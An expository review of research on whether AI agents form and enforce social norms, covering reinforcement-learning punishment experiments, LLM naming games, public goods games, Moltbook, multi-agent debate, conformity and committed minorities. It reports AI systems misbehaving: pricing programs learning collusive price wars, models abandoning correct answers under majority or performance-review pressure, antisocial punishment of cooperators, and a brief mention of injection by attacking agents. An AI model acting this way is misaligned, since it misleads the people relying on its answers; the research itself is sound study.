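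This is good evidence that pointless rules can help, though not for the reason that *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* gives. Agents that start out unable to steer or aim have a lot to gain from practice at enforcing rules. A language-model agent that can report an offender in one sentence has much less to gain from practice, so for such agents the case for pointless rules depends mainly on the information the rules provide. The berries were also plentiful and the poison harmed only the eater, so the taboo solved a learning problem, and breaking it was not free riding.

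### An authority on what counts as a breach

Köster's agents had to infer the rule from colours and rewards, whereas people can often ask what a rule is. In medieval Iceland, a law speaker declared which acts were unlawful, and ordinary citizens enforced the law. The law speaker was a classification institution in Hadfield's sense.

Such an authority can be worth following even if it has no force of its own, for the same reason that a traffic light is. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses two drivers who meet at a crossing. Suppose each gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Without a signal, the only Nash equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy has each stopping at random half the time and earning 2 on average.

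Now suppose the drivers have a light that shows red to both of them a third of the time and otherwise shows green to just one. A driver who sees green knows the other sees red, so going scores 4 instead of 3. A driver who sees red knows the other is equally likely to have red or green. Stopping and going then both score 2 on average, so a driver gains nothing by running the light. If both drivers obey, they average about 2.67.

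Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. It holds only if the light shows red to both drivers at most 1/(1 + 2L) of the time, where L is what a driver gains by going when the other stops. Here L is 1, so the limit is a third. Beyond that, drivers who see red do better by going. *Normative Modules* (2024) uses the same reasoning to argue that if everyone else punishes what an institution classifies as a breach, no agent gains by punishing from its own list.

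Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, in *Altared Environments* (2024), tested whether such an institution helps learners. They used a version of the berry-planting game with an "altar", a patch that displayed red berries, in the middle of the map. An agent that stepped on it kept the image in memory. Agents gained 10 points for hitting an agent that had planted another colour or nothing, and lost 10 for hitting one that had planted red. A second group had the same rewards but no altar, and agents in a third group neither gained nor lost points for hitting others.

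The third group never settled on a colour. The other two reached more than 95 per cent red, but the group with the altar did so faster, earned more from berries and had fewer free riders. Its agents also kept punishing idlers, whereas those without the altar largely stopped punishing anyone.

However, the altar in *Altared Environments* always showed red. The agents could have learned from the rewards alone that red was correct, as the group without an altar did, so the experiment does not show that they learned to consult an authority. To show that, the agents would have to adjust their behaviour when the altar's colour changed. Trivedi and colleagues left this test to later work, along with altars that contradict each other.

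### Who pays the punishers?

In each of these successful experiments, the researchers rewarded agents for punishing. *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) tested how much the size of that reward matters. Populations of five learning agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent had a public reputation score, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In some populations, agents used these scores to choose their partners, so a popular agent played more games and could earn more. Partner choice might therefore have made punishing worthwhile without any other reward.

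Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. When punishers got 7 points back for punishing a defector, a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, whether or not agents could choose their partners. When punishers got 12 back, a net gain of 2, every population learned to do both.

This shows that the second-order free-rider problem returns as soon as punishing stops benefiting the punisher. Reputation might still reward punishers under other conditions. Agents here chose partners only once every ten rounds, so any benefit from a better reputation came late, and such learners handle delayed consequences badly, as Köster's agents did.

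Dasgupta and Musolesi also compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment by outsiders. Populations with third-party punishment cooperated more than those with direct punishment. Populations with both cooperated most and learned fastest, but they also earned the least in total. They never stopped punishing cooperators, and they had twice as many opportunities to do so. Populations that combined direct punishment with a choice of partners earned the most. They went through a long early period of defection and antisocial punishment, but then learned to punish almost only defectors and eventually punished very little.

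The hand-built rewards therefore limit what these experiments can show. They give agents a motive to punish, as anger seems to do for people. Developers could build such a motive into their agents, but a company whose agent competes with others would do better to leave it out and let rival agents do the punishing.

In the experiments of Köster, Trivedi, and Dasgupta and Musolesi, the simulation also tracked who had broken the rule and rewarded punishment only when its target was guilty. A real platform would first have to find out who was guilty. The Classifier Norm Model does not need this information because it rewards agents for agreeing with the group, but then nothing corrects the group when it is wrong. The experiments do show that once agents are rewarded for punishing the right targets, simple learners can learn to do so and others will learn to obey.

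### Joining a group that already has a norm

A newcomer to an established group faces a different problem, because the others already enforce a norm and it only has to work out what they punish. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer among scripted agents in simulated shops and cafés. Each group had one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form, and a red cross visible to all marked every offender. The newcomer succeeded if it finished its task without breaking the norm.

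Reinforcement learners that trained separately on each norm succeeded in 8.0 or 12.7 per cent of tests, depending on their network design, and in 2 per cent when the room was unfamiliar. Nearly all their successes involved rules about where an agent may go. One design completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for breaches and collisions, but only about 11 per cent with the penalties in place. The penalties seem to have discouraged it from finishing the task more than they taught it the rule. However, these learners had only a million steps of practice per norm, whereas Köster's and Vinitsky's learners had hundreds of millions. The best language model, which had no training on the norms, succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time.

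Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on some norms and then tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent at best. The trained model still rarely changed its beliefs about the norm after watching other agents, so it missed most of the evidence that a public sanction provides.

A sanction gives offenders a reason to stop and shows everyone else what the rule is. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred shared rules from one another's behaviour without any sanctions, though the paper leaves open what would motivate them to comply. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that standard reinforcement learning has trouble explaining how onlookers learn from a sanction, because it treats punishment as a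 number subtracted from the offender's reward. The paper instead treats a sanction as information that makes anyone who sees or hears of it less likely to act as the offender did in a similar situation. A language-model agent can get this information by reading a rebuke addressed to someone else, without further training.

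## Do language-model agents form and enforce norms?

The learners in those experiments started with no information about human behavior, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. Language-model agents may therefore behave alike without having influenced each other. If none of the agents on the advertising network swore in their posts, they might have a norm against swearing, or their training might have made each of them polite.

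### Three tests

In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge propose three tests for telling these cases apart. The first is whether the behaviour becomes more uniform across the group. If it does, the second is whether it fades when the agents can no longer reward and punish one another. If it fades, those rewards and punishments were sustaining it. If it persists, the third test is whether the group enforced it earlier and has since internalised it, as people do with some norms. If not, something else explains the behaviour, as when animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water hole because there is no other.

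Finally, researchers rerun the group many times under similar conditions to see whether it can settle on something different. This rules out behaviour that agents force on one another but that could hardly have turned out differently. For example, trading firms race to react to price changes because the fastest takes the profit. A new cable cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Every market with the same design ends up in this race. By contrast, the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020 learned by trial and error to keep prices high and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, but the prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

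The tests require each agent to have a stake, meaning something that it acts as if it cares about and that the other agents can affect. The agents don't need to understand norms.

### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. A program paired the agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its prompt mentioned a single partner, not a population.

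All agents in a group ran on the same model. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history was about equally likely to choose either letter, but its later choices favoured M. After playing M, then Q, and failing both times, it went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Such differences led whole groups to favour M, although testing a single agent at the start would have found no preference.

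Anagnou and Salge count the shared letter as a norm because the agents converge, different runs end on different letters, and each agent can make its partner lose points by failing to match. But they infer from the rules of the game that the points sustain the shared choice, and did not test this by removing them. Their definition is also broad enough to include conventions. An agent that picks the wrong letter loses points automatically, so the game shows that language models can settle on a shared choice, but not that they would enforce a rule that some of them would rather break.

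The number of agents playing the game can affect whether it passes the rerun test. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "straight" and "gay". They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories. They could then simulate thousands of agents with little computation by drawing words with those probabilities.

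A few chance matches early on can make either word win in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the model's bias determines the winner. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and finally 100 as the populations grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, every group that agrees at all agrees on the same word, so the word is no longer a norm by the rerun test.

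Questioning one agent did not reliably predict which option a group would settle on. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Developers may therefore have to test a large population to learn what it will settle on. Flint and colleagues studied only groups whose agents all ran on the same model, whereas agents on an open network would run on several.

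Group size may affect other kinds of influence differently. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined how agents' opinions respond to those of their group, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the model's built-in bias tended to shrink.

### The first punishment experiments

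Agents in a naming game have no reason to cheat. To test whether language models would enforce a rule that agents are tempted to break, researchers had them play games from economists' experiments with people. Most of the models in these first experiments are now out of date.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) has twelve agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round, half of them may give units to a partner they have not met before, who receives double the amount given. Donors can see what their partner gave last time and a little about how earlier partners behaved. After twelve rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. If every agent always gave everything, they would end with an average of 30,720 units.

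Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting improvement. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold cannot recover. When they let donors see only their partner's last donation, cooperation among Claude agents grew less, which is partial evidence that the agents' reactions to one another sustained cooperation.

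In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65 per cent, and little changed. Claude agents became richer when they had the option, but they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four of the 7,200 across all five runs. The threat may have kept them generous, since the prompt warned that others might punish them too. But the runs varied so widely that the gain could also be due to chance.

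Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, rebuilt Axelrod's game with seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent could take a test worth about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more, and everyone could see who had cheated. The agents then took turns to speak, and any of them could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompts specified how bold and how vengeful each agent should be on a scale of one to seven.

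Agents punished each other often only when the prompts made them both very bold and very vengeful. Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten games with such agents. In two of these, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents who punished cheating, judging that they were disrupting order. In two more, a cheater avenged another cheater who had been punished. In another two, nobody punished anyone.

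Horiguchi and colleagues describe the punishing of punishers as a kind of metanorm. But under Axelrod's metanorm, people punish those who fail to punish cheats, whereas these agents punished those who did punish cheats, which protected cheating. This is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's theory, in which punishment can maintain almost any behaviour. The agents were also instructed to be vengeful, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often they would punish without that instruction.

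In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents picked one of two groups and played a public goods game within it. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. In one group, members also received 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The table compares some of the models with people who had played a similar game.

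| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the others. The o1-mini agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. One of them wrote that, without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

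However, reasoning may not explain the difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning, and its average contribution rose with each level, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, though the last figure comes from a single run.

All the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people mostly punished. A reward moves a token from one member to another, so the group loses nothing, while each token spent on punishment destroys four. The most cooperative models may therefore have found a way to keep contributions up with less loss to the group. But agents chose their own group, and those already inclined to contribute may have preferred the one with sanctions, so comparing the groups cannot show that the sanctions made them contribute.

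In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by not telling agents how their actions would affect their payoffs. The agents fished a shared lake and used up a fixed amount of wealth each round. They could pay to punish others, see how a few others were doing, and propose and vote on a rule in plain language. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

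When fish multiplied quickly, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while those on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually ended around round 30. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning does not always undermine cooperation. Its groups kept adjusting their rule and later cautiously raised the permitted effort, while the GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs. Some groups that started out altruistic caught so little that members starved.

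The researchers then switched off voting, learning from others, or both, for three of the models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups with only learning from others and 27.1 for groups with only voting. The benefit of voting depended on the model, and GPT-4o groups with only voting lasted just 16.7 rounds. These comparisons did not isolate the effect of punishment. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment from a version with simple scripted agents, and cooperation collapsed faster. Removing punishment is the second of Anagnou and Salge's tests, but nobody ran it on the language models.

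### Results from 2026

More recent comparisons confirm that language models form conventions but cast doubt on whether punishment works among them as it does among people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of agents settled on a convention for ten of the twelve models tested. In a public goods game, first-round contributions were close to people's for eight of eleven models. Without punishment, however, contributions did not decline over time as they do among people. The option to punish lowered contributions for four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, whereas it raises them among people.

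The models that punished most also had the largest falls in contributions (correlation −0.84). The paper concludes that agents understand punishment but respond to it in the opposite way to people. The correlation alone does not show this, because falling contributions might also provoke more punishment. The four models that contributed less when punishment was available are better evidence.

Misdirected punishment may be part of the problem. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents that contributed more received more punishment. Among people, such antisocial punishment is often revenge, but being punished hardly changed how likely these agents were to punish. The pattern also held whether the researchers called the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The paper describes this as a secondary finding that still needs independent replication.

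In at least one experiment, however, agents used punishment well. In a public goods game in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished each other in every run, and final contributions were always higher than without punishment. After some early punishment, contributions stayed high without any more, as they did in Gächter's long games with people. The paper presents this as an example of a successful replication, so it doesn't show that most agents use punishment well.

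Agents may also be slow to think of punishing one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have, in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by the simulation or an overseer. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although an evolutionary search for good rules found such a rule. Leaving penalties to an official is not necessarily a mistake, and some of the communities Ostrom studied appointed monitors. But a group that relies only on an overseer has no peer sanction to fall back on if the overseer fails.

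### Complaints on Moltbook

All these agents played games that researchers had designed. Moltbook is a public social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reported that it had over two million registered agents, in communities organized by topic.

*MoltNet* (2026) examined what happened when posts for trading a digital token invaded communities with other interests. At least one complaint appeared in 21 of the 30 invaded communities that discussed the trading, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed it without having been invaded. This looks like peer sanction by argument, but one complaint is a low threshold, and a count of complaints does not show whether the posts stopped. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may respond to sanctions only in words, by apologising and promising to change, so researchers need to measure what the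 agents do afterwards.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) studied how agents reply to posts that urge others to act. Such posts can spread unsafe instructions. According to the summary in *Form Without Function* (2026), about 18 per cent of 39,026 posts contained such language, but toxic replies were rare, which suggested that the agents were regulating themselves. A simpler explanation is that models trained to be polite would seldom write toxic replies even if no other agent enforced a norm.

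Researchers cannot switch off replies on a live network to find out which explanation is right. Anagnou and Salge suggest using the network's logs to reconstruct its state at a given moment and rerunning it as a simulation. Researchers could then cut the channels through which agents affect one another and see whether the behaviour persists.

### Do the models already know the games?

Language models' training data may include descriptions of these games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the naming-game prompt ten times each and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing a known result rather than forming a convention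 of their own.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, replied that the models had not recognised the population game. Every model they asked answered that it was playing against a single partner. If agents had kept their first successful letter, different pairs would have been stuck on different letters. Recalling the research also wouldn't have shown agents which letter to choose. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established letter for another without outside pressure, and in other runs a committed minority could overturn the established letter.

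The reply makes a good case that training data did not determine which letter the groups chose. It is less persuasive on why groups converge. Even simple simulated agents converge in this game, and the points give any player an obvious reason to repeat a choice that succeeded and change one that failed. A language model could converge by recalling research on the game or by inferring this strategy from its prompt, and the outcome would look the same.

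This objection applies more strongly to the punishment experiments, because the human results are famous. The prompt in *Corrupted by Reasoning* even identifies the game as a public goods game. In *Bias Cascade*, the model that used punishment successfully had also correctly predicted that it would raise contributions. But recall cannot easily explain why punishment lowered contributions in other groups, since a model that imitated the published results would have raised them.

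Barrie and Törnberg point out that knowing the games can influence people too, as economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that game theory predicts. For agents at work, it matters more whether the behaviour carries over from games to their actual tasks. An agent that punishes free riders because it recognises a textbook game may do nothing about a rival's false claim on an advertising network.

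Anagnou and Salge object instead that the experimenters supply the agents' stake in the outcome. Vallinder and Hughes, for example, told each agent that its goal was to end with as many units as possible. Once an agent has that goal and knows the payoffs, much of what it does follows from the rules of the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left out the goal but still described the payoffs. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs but gave agents initial beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", that also supplied something to value.

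Working agents often have vaguer instructions. A purchasing agent whose owner tells it to get a good deal may also try to be helpful to the supplier's agent, and no score determines which matters more. Which one the agent favors depends partly on emulated stakes, which a model shows because of its training rather than its prompt. Anagnou and Salge propose looking for these stakes by putting the same models in the same situation with and without a stated payoff, and by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how they respond to users.

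This objection is weaker when owners give their agents a score to maximise. The advertising agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation competed for votes, and a company might well reward a real agent for clicks or sales. A game with an explicit payoff is a reasonable model of such an agent's situation, but it cannot show which wrongs the agent would punish when punishing them would not help its score.

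## Can AI agents settle a disagreement by arguing?

Punishing a rival takes resources and can start a feud, so agents might do better to argue first. Suppose again that a seller advertises twelve hours of battery life for earphones that run for six. If a rival disputes the claim, the dispute can end in three ways. The seller may correct the post because the rival's test results are convincing. It may give in because every other agent in the thread says the figure is false. Or a moderator may investigate and order a correction.

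Suppose the earphones really do run for twelve hours. The rival would struggle to find good evidence against the claim, and a competent moderator would leave it alone. But a thread full of agents calling the claim false would put as much pressure on the seller as if it were false. Unlike good reasons and competent rulings, pressure from numbers discourages unpopular views even when they are right. The number of agents who reject a claim is informative if each has checked it independently, but much less so if most have copied one another.

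### Debate and voting

Researchers mostly study argument between language models through multi-agent debate. Several agents, usually copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which examines how such debates fail, uses this procedure. Researchers can test whether the discussion helps by comparing the result with a vote on the first answers.

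*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison with groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Much of the gap for Qwen comes from mathematics. On simple arithmetic, a vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but five rounds of debate lowered this to 67 per cent. When arithmetic and school mathematics are excluded, two rounds of debate did slightly better than a vote, at 70.3 per cent against 69.1. For Llama, voting stayed ahead on the remaining tasks too.

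Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. When an agent reads the group's answers, it adds one to the matching tally for each answer it reads. Suppose an agent's tallies are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three are right and two are wrong. Its tallies become 9 and 6, and its chance of answering correctly is still 60 per cent. Mathematicians call this chance a martingale, because its expected value after each update equals its current value. A vote among five such agents before any discussion would be right about 68 per cent of the time, because independent mistakes partly cancel out.

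The agents in this model count answers and ignore reasons. The proof therefore shows that being swayed by how many others give an answer does not make agents more accurate on average, but we can conclude little from it about persuasion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents draw inferences about an underlying concept from one another's responses. In that theory, debate can beat a vote under certain conditions, including one about whether a correct answer is present at the start.

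Reasons have some influence on language models. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the reasoning from the final answers in the messages that agents read in a debate. For one model, a peer's reasoning alone moved an agent about twice as far as the answer alone. This is evidence that reasons persuade agents, but not that good reasons persuade them better than bad ones. The source also mattered. Agents gave the same message much more weight when the researchers relabelled it as the agent's own earlier answer. A good track record also swayed them more than the title of professor.

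An agent's explanation of why it changed its mind is a poor guide to what persuaded it. Batra and colleagues stopped agents right after they had read their peers' messages. Of those that were about to change their answers, 49 to 65 per cent already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 13 to 35 per cent of agents that changed their answers after reconsidering alone. Many of the debaters had apparently settled on an answer before writing any reasons for it.

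Debate also makes agents more likely to be wrong together. Three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. That is three if their errors are unrelated, and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where they had disagreed at first, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone for as long.

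Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote for two of the three models, and made no clear difference for the third. Debate also increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with agents reconsidering alone. When agents started out split two to one and ended up unanimous, they chose the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. The minority agent may have deferred to the majority, or it may have been persuaded, since a majority is more likely to be right. All three models were small, and larger ones might argue better.

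Debate sometimes beats a vote. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents that debated for five rounds inferred unstated attributes correctly 87.91 per cent of the time, compared with 86.69 per cent for a vote among ten separate answers. *L-MAD* (2026) tested debate on legal questions and attributes the gains of more capable models to real corrections. In one example, an agent pointed out an exception clause that a single agent had missed, and the others agreed. The others can easily check such an argument by rereading the clause. Debate might also settle a dispute over earphones if a rival could link to a test, but less easily if the agents could offer only unsupported claims.

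### Yielding to the majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people sometimes misjudge the length of a line to match a group's wrong answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted such experiments to language models. All the models moved towards the majority to some extent, whether or not their first answer was correct. They conformed more when they were uncertain and when the majority's messages sounded more natural.

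Models differ widely in how often they give up a correct answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 models faced groups that unanimously gave a wrong answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they abandoned between 1.8 and 83.7 per cent of their correct answers. A model's knowledge predicted how easily it gave way, but its size did not. Models conformed most in the subjects where they scored worst.

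Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. When the researchers counted only answers that a model had also kept when a single wrong peer disagreed, the unanimous group overturned 14.7 per cent of them. Deferring to others when unsure is often sensible, and a model that never did so could not be corrected. As the paper's title indicates, the available remedies make models better at resisting wrong peers but less open to correction.

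A single ally makes it much easier for people to hold out against a majority. Language models seem to depend more on how many peers are on each side. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model faced seven peers, some of whom contradicted the wrong answer in some trials. Small models conformed 27.8 per cent of the time without an ally and 29.2 per cent with one. Their conformity fell to 3.5 per cent only with four allies, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. Large models conformed 7.1 per cent of the time without an ally, and less with each one added. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity similarly rose from 32.6 to 69.9 per cent as the majority grew from three agents to six. But one dissenter made another model, Qwen2 72B, conform more in one version of the test.

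In these experiments, a model may yield because it takes the others' answers as evidence or because it is responding to social pressure. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated these two causes by using a question with no right answer. A model had to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. Its prompt gave it a preference for one and reported that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. The researchers then changed a single sentence, which said the ballot was either secret or open to the whole group. The model had the same information about its colleagues' preferences in both versions, so any difference in its votes came from whether the group would see them.

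Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was open. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the open ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Some models also conformed more when they expected to keep working with the same colleagues. To measure the effect of information, the researchers told the models that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, and five models conformed more. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, did not respond to social pressure or information.

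So the prospect of being judged can change what an agent does even when it has nothing to learn from its peers, and peer sanction depends on this effect. Bito and colleagues also found that influence could spread through irrelevant details. After reading that a group had repeatedly backed a speaker in a green shirt, three models became more likely to agree with a stranger in a green shirt, though one became less likely to. However, an agent has little reason to insist on an apple over another fruit, so giving way may be only courtesy. It does not show that the same model would withdraw a true claim under the same pressure.

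### Minorities that never yield

Most conformity experiments test a single model against a majority, but a minority that never changes its choice may also convert a whole group. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this in their naming game, in which agents score by choosing the same letter as their partner. Once a group had settled on one of two letters, the researchers introduced committed agents, which always played the other. Ordinary agents lost points when they met a committed agent and sometimes switched. If there were enough committed agents, ordinary agents began to encounter the new letter when playing each other too, and the whole group switched. With fewer committed agents, the group stayed mixed.

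In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority needed to make up about 25 per cent of the group to overturn a convention. For language models, the figure ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. The lowest figure came from Llama 3, where one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough. The Llama 3 agents remembered only their last three encounters rather than five, which may have made them easier to sway. It took more committed agents to overturn a letter that the model favoured than one it did not.

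How often members meet the new letter determines whether the group changes, regardless of whether the letter is an improvement. A few agents that always cited sources might establish the habit on a network where nobody does, and a few that never cited them could end the habit where it exists. Either change takes fewer agents when it agrees with the model's bias, and can fail when it doesn't. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that an attacker might also use injection, slipping instructions into what other agents read.

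The two sides are less evenly matched when agents can gain by breaking a rule, as sellers can by advertising dishonestly. Other sellers would already be tempted to join a committed group of liars, so a committed group of honest sellers would probably need sanctions as well as persistence to win them over. The naming-game experiments do not test this.

### A harmful member

Committed agents are harmless when they only promote a letter. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, studied how a group responds to a member that behaves badly. They first let ten agents running on Claude 2.1 mingle at a simulated cocktail party for 30 rounds, choosing whom to talk to and what about. The agents formed small circles of regular partners. Some of them then played a public goods game in pairs. Each player had $100, and the researchers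 multiplied the pair's total contribution by 1.3 and split the result equally between them.

The harmful member was a player that contributed nothing. Agents that had not been to the party gave $72.50 on average before meeting this free rider and $34 in their next game. Their next partners then cut their own contributions from $80 to $27, so the free rider also reduced giving by agents that had never met it. Agents that had been to the party were less affected. In the two groups that the researchers followed, contributions fell from $100 to $79.75 and $86.75, and the next partners did not cut theirs.

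Lai and colleagues argued that the agents had developed trust and social norms that could protect a group from "poisoning" by bad actors. But no agent argued with the free rider, punished it or refused to play with it. The experiment measured whether the free rider's victims stayed generous to others. Such generosity limits the spread of bad behaviour but gives the offender no reason to stop. The free rider also expressed no harmful views. And the conversations at the party were so consistently positive that they may have just filled the agents' memories with cooperative language, which would affect their next choice much as trust and norms would.

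*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, comes closer to testing harmful views. It gave some members of a group a false passage that supported a wrong answer, and these agents argued sincerely for what they had read. Some of the questions asked whether an action was ethical, so an agent could end up defending a wrong moral verdict. The experiment compared debates among three agents with votes by three agents that answered separately, with the same number having read the passage in each case.

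When one of the three agents was misled, debate never did significantly better than a vote. On the moral questions it did worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. Two well-informed agents can outvote the misled one, but if they talk to it first, it sometimes wins one of them over. The misled agent had more influence because it disagreed more often and because the last speaker sometimes decided the outcome, not because it was more persuasive than any other dissenter. When a debate ended with the last speaker's answer instead of a vote, the group adopted the misled agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases if that agent spoke last, and in at most 17 per cent if it spoke first.

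Debate was more useful when most or all of the agents were misled. In those cases a vote usually fails, but debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points for two of the models, or 29 when the last speaker decided the answer. The third model, Llama 3.3, gained only on some tasks. Still, a group whose members had all read the false passage did much worse than a single agent that had not read it.

Groups with a well-informed majority mostly reached the right answer without persuading the misled members. In debates among five agents, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misled agents that started out wrong ended up right. A correct majority may be good enough for a committee, which needs only one decision. On an open network, each agent acts for itself, so an outvoted agent can still do what it argued for.

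Becker and colleagues also tried two remedies. First, they added a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. The warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all the agents were misled, and did no measurable harm when the information was true. Second, they added an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. This agent never raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The researchers suggest that its list came too late, because the other agents had already stated their answers.

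### Letting a third party decide

If agents can't persuade one another, they could debate before a judge. Two agents argue for opposite answers, and a person or another model decides between them. The judge has to recognise the better argument, but doesn't have to be able to find the answer alone.

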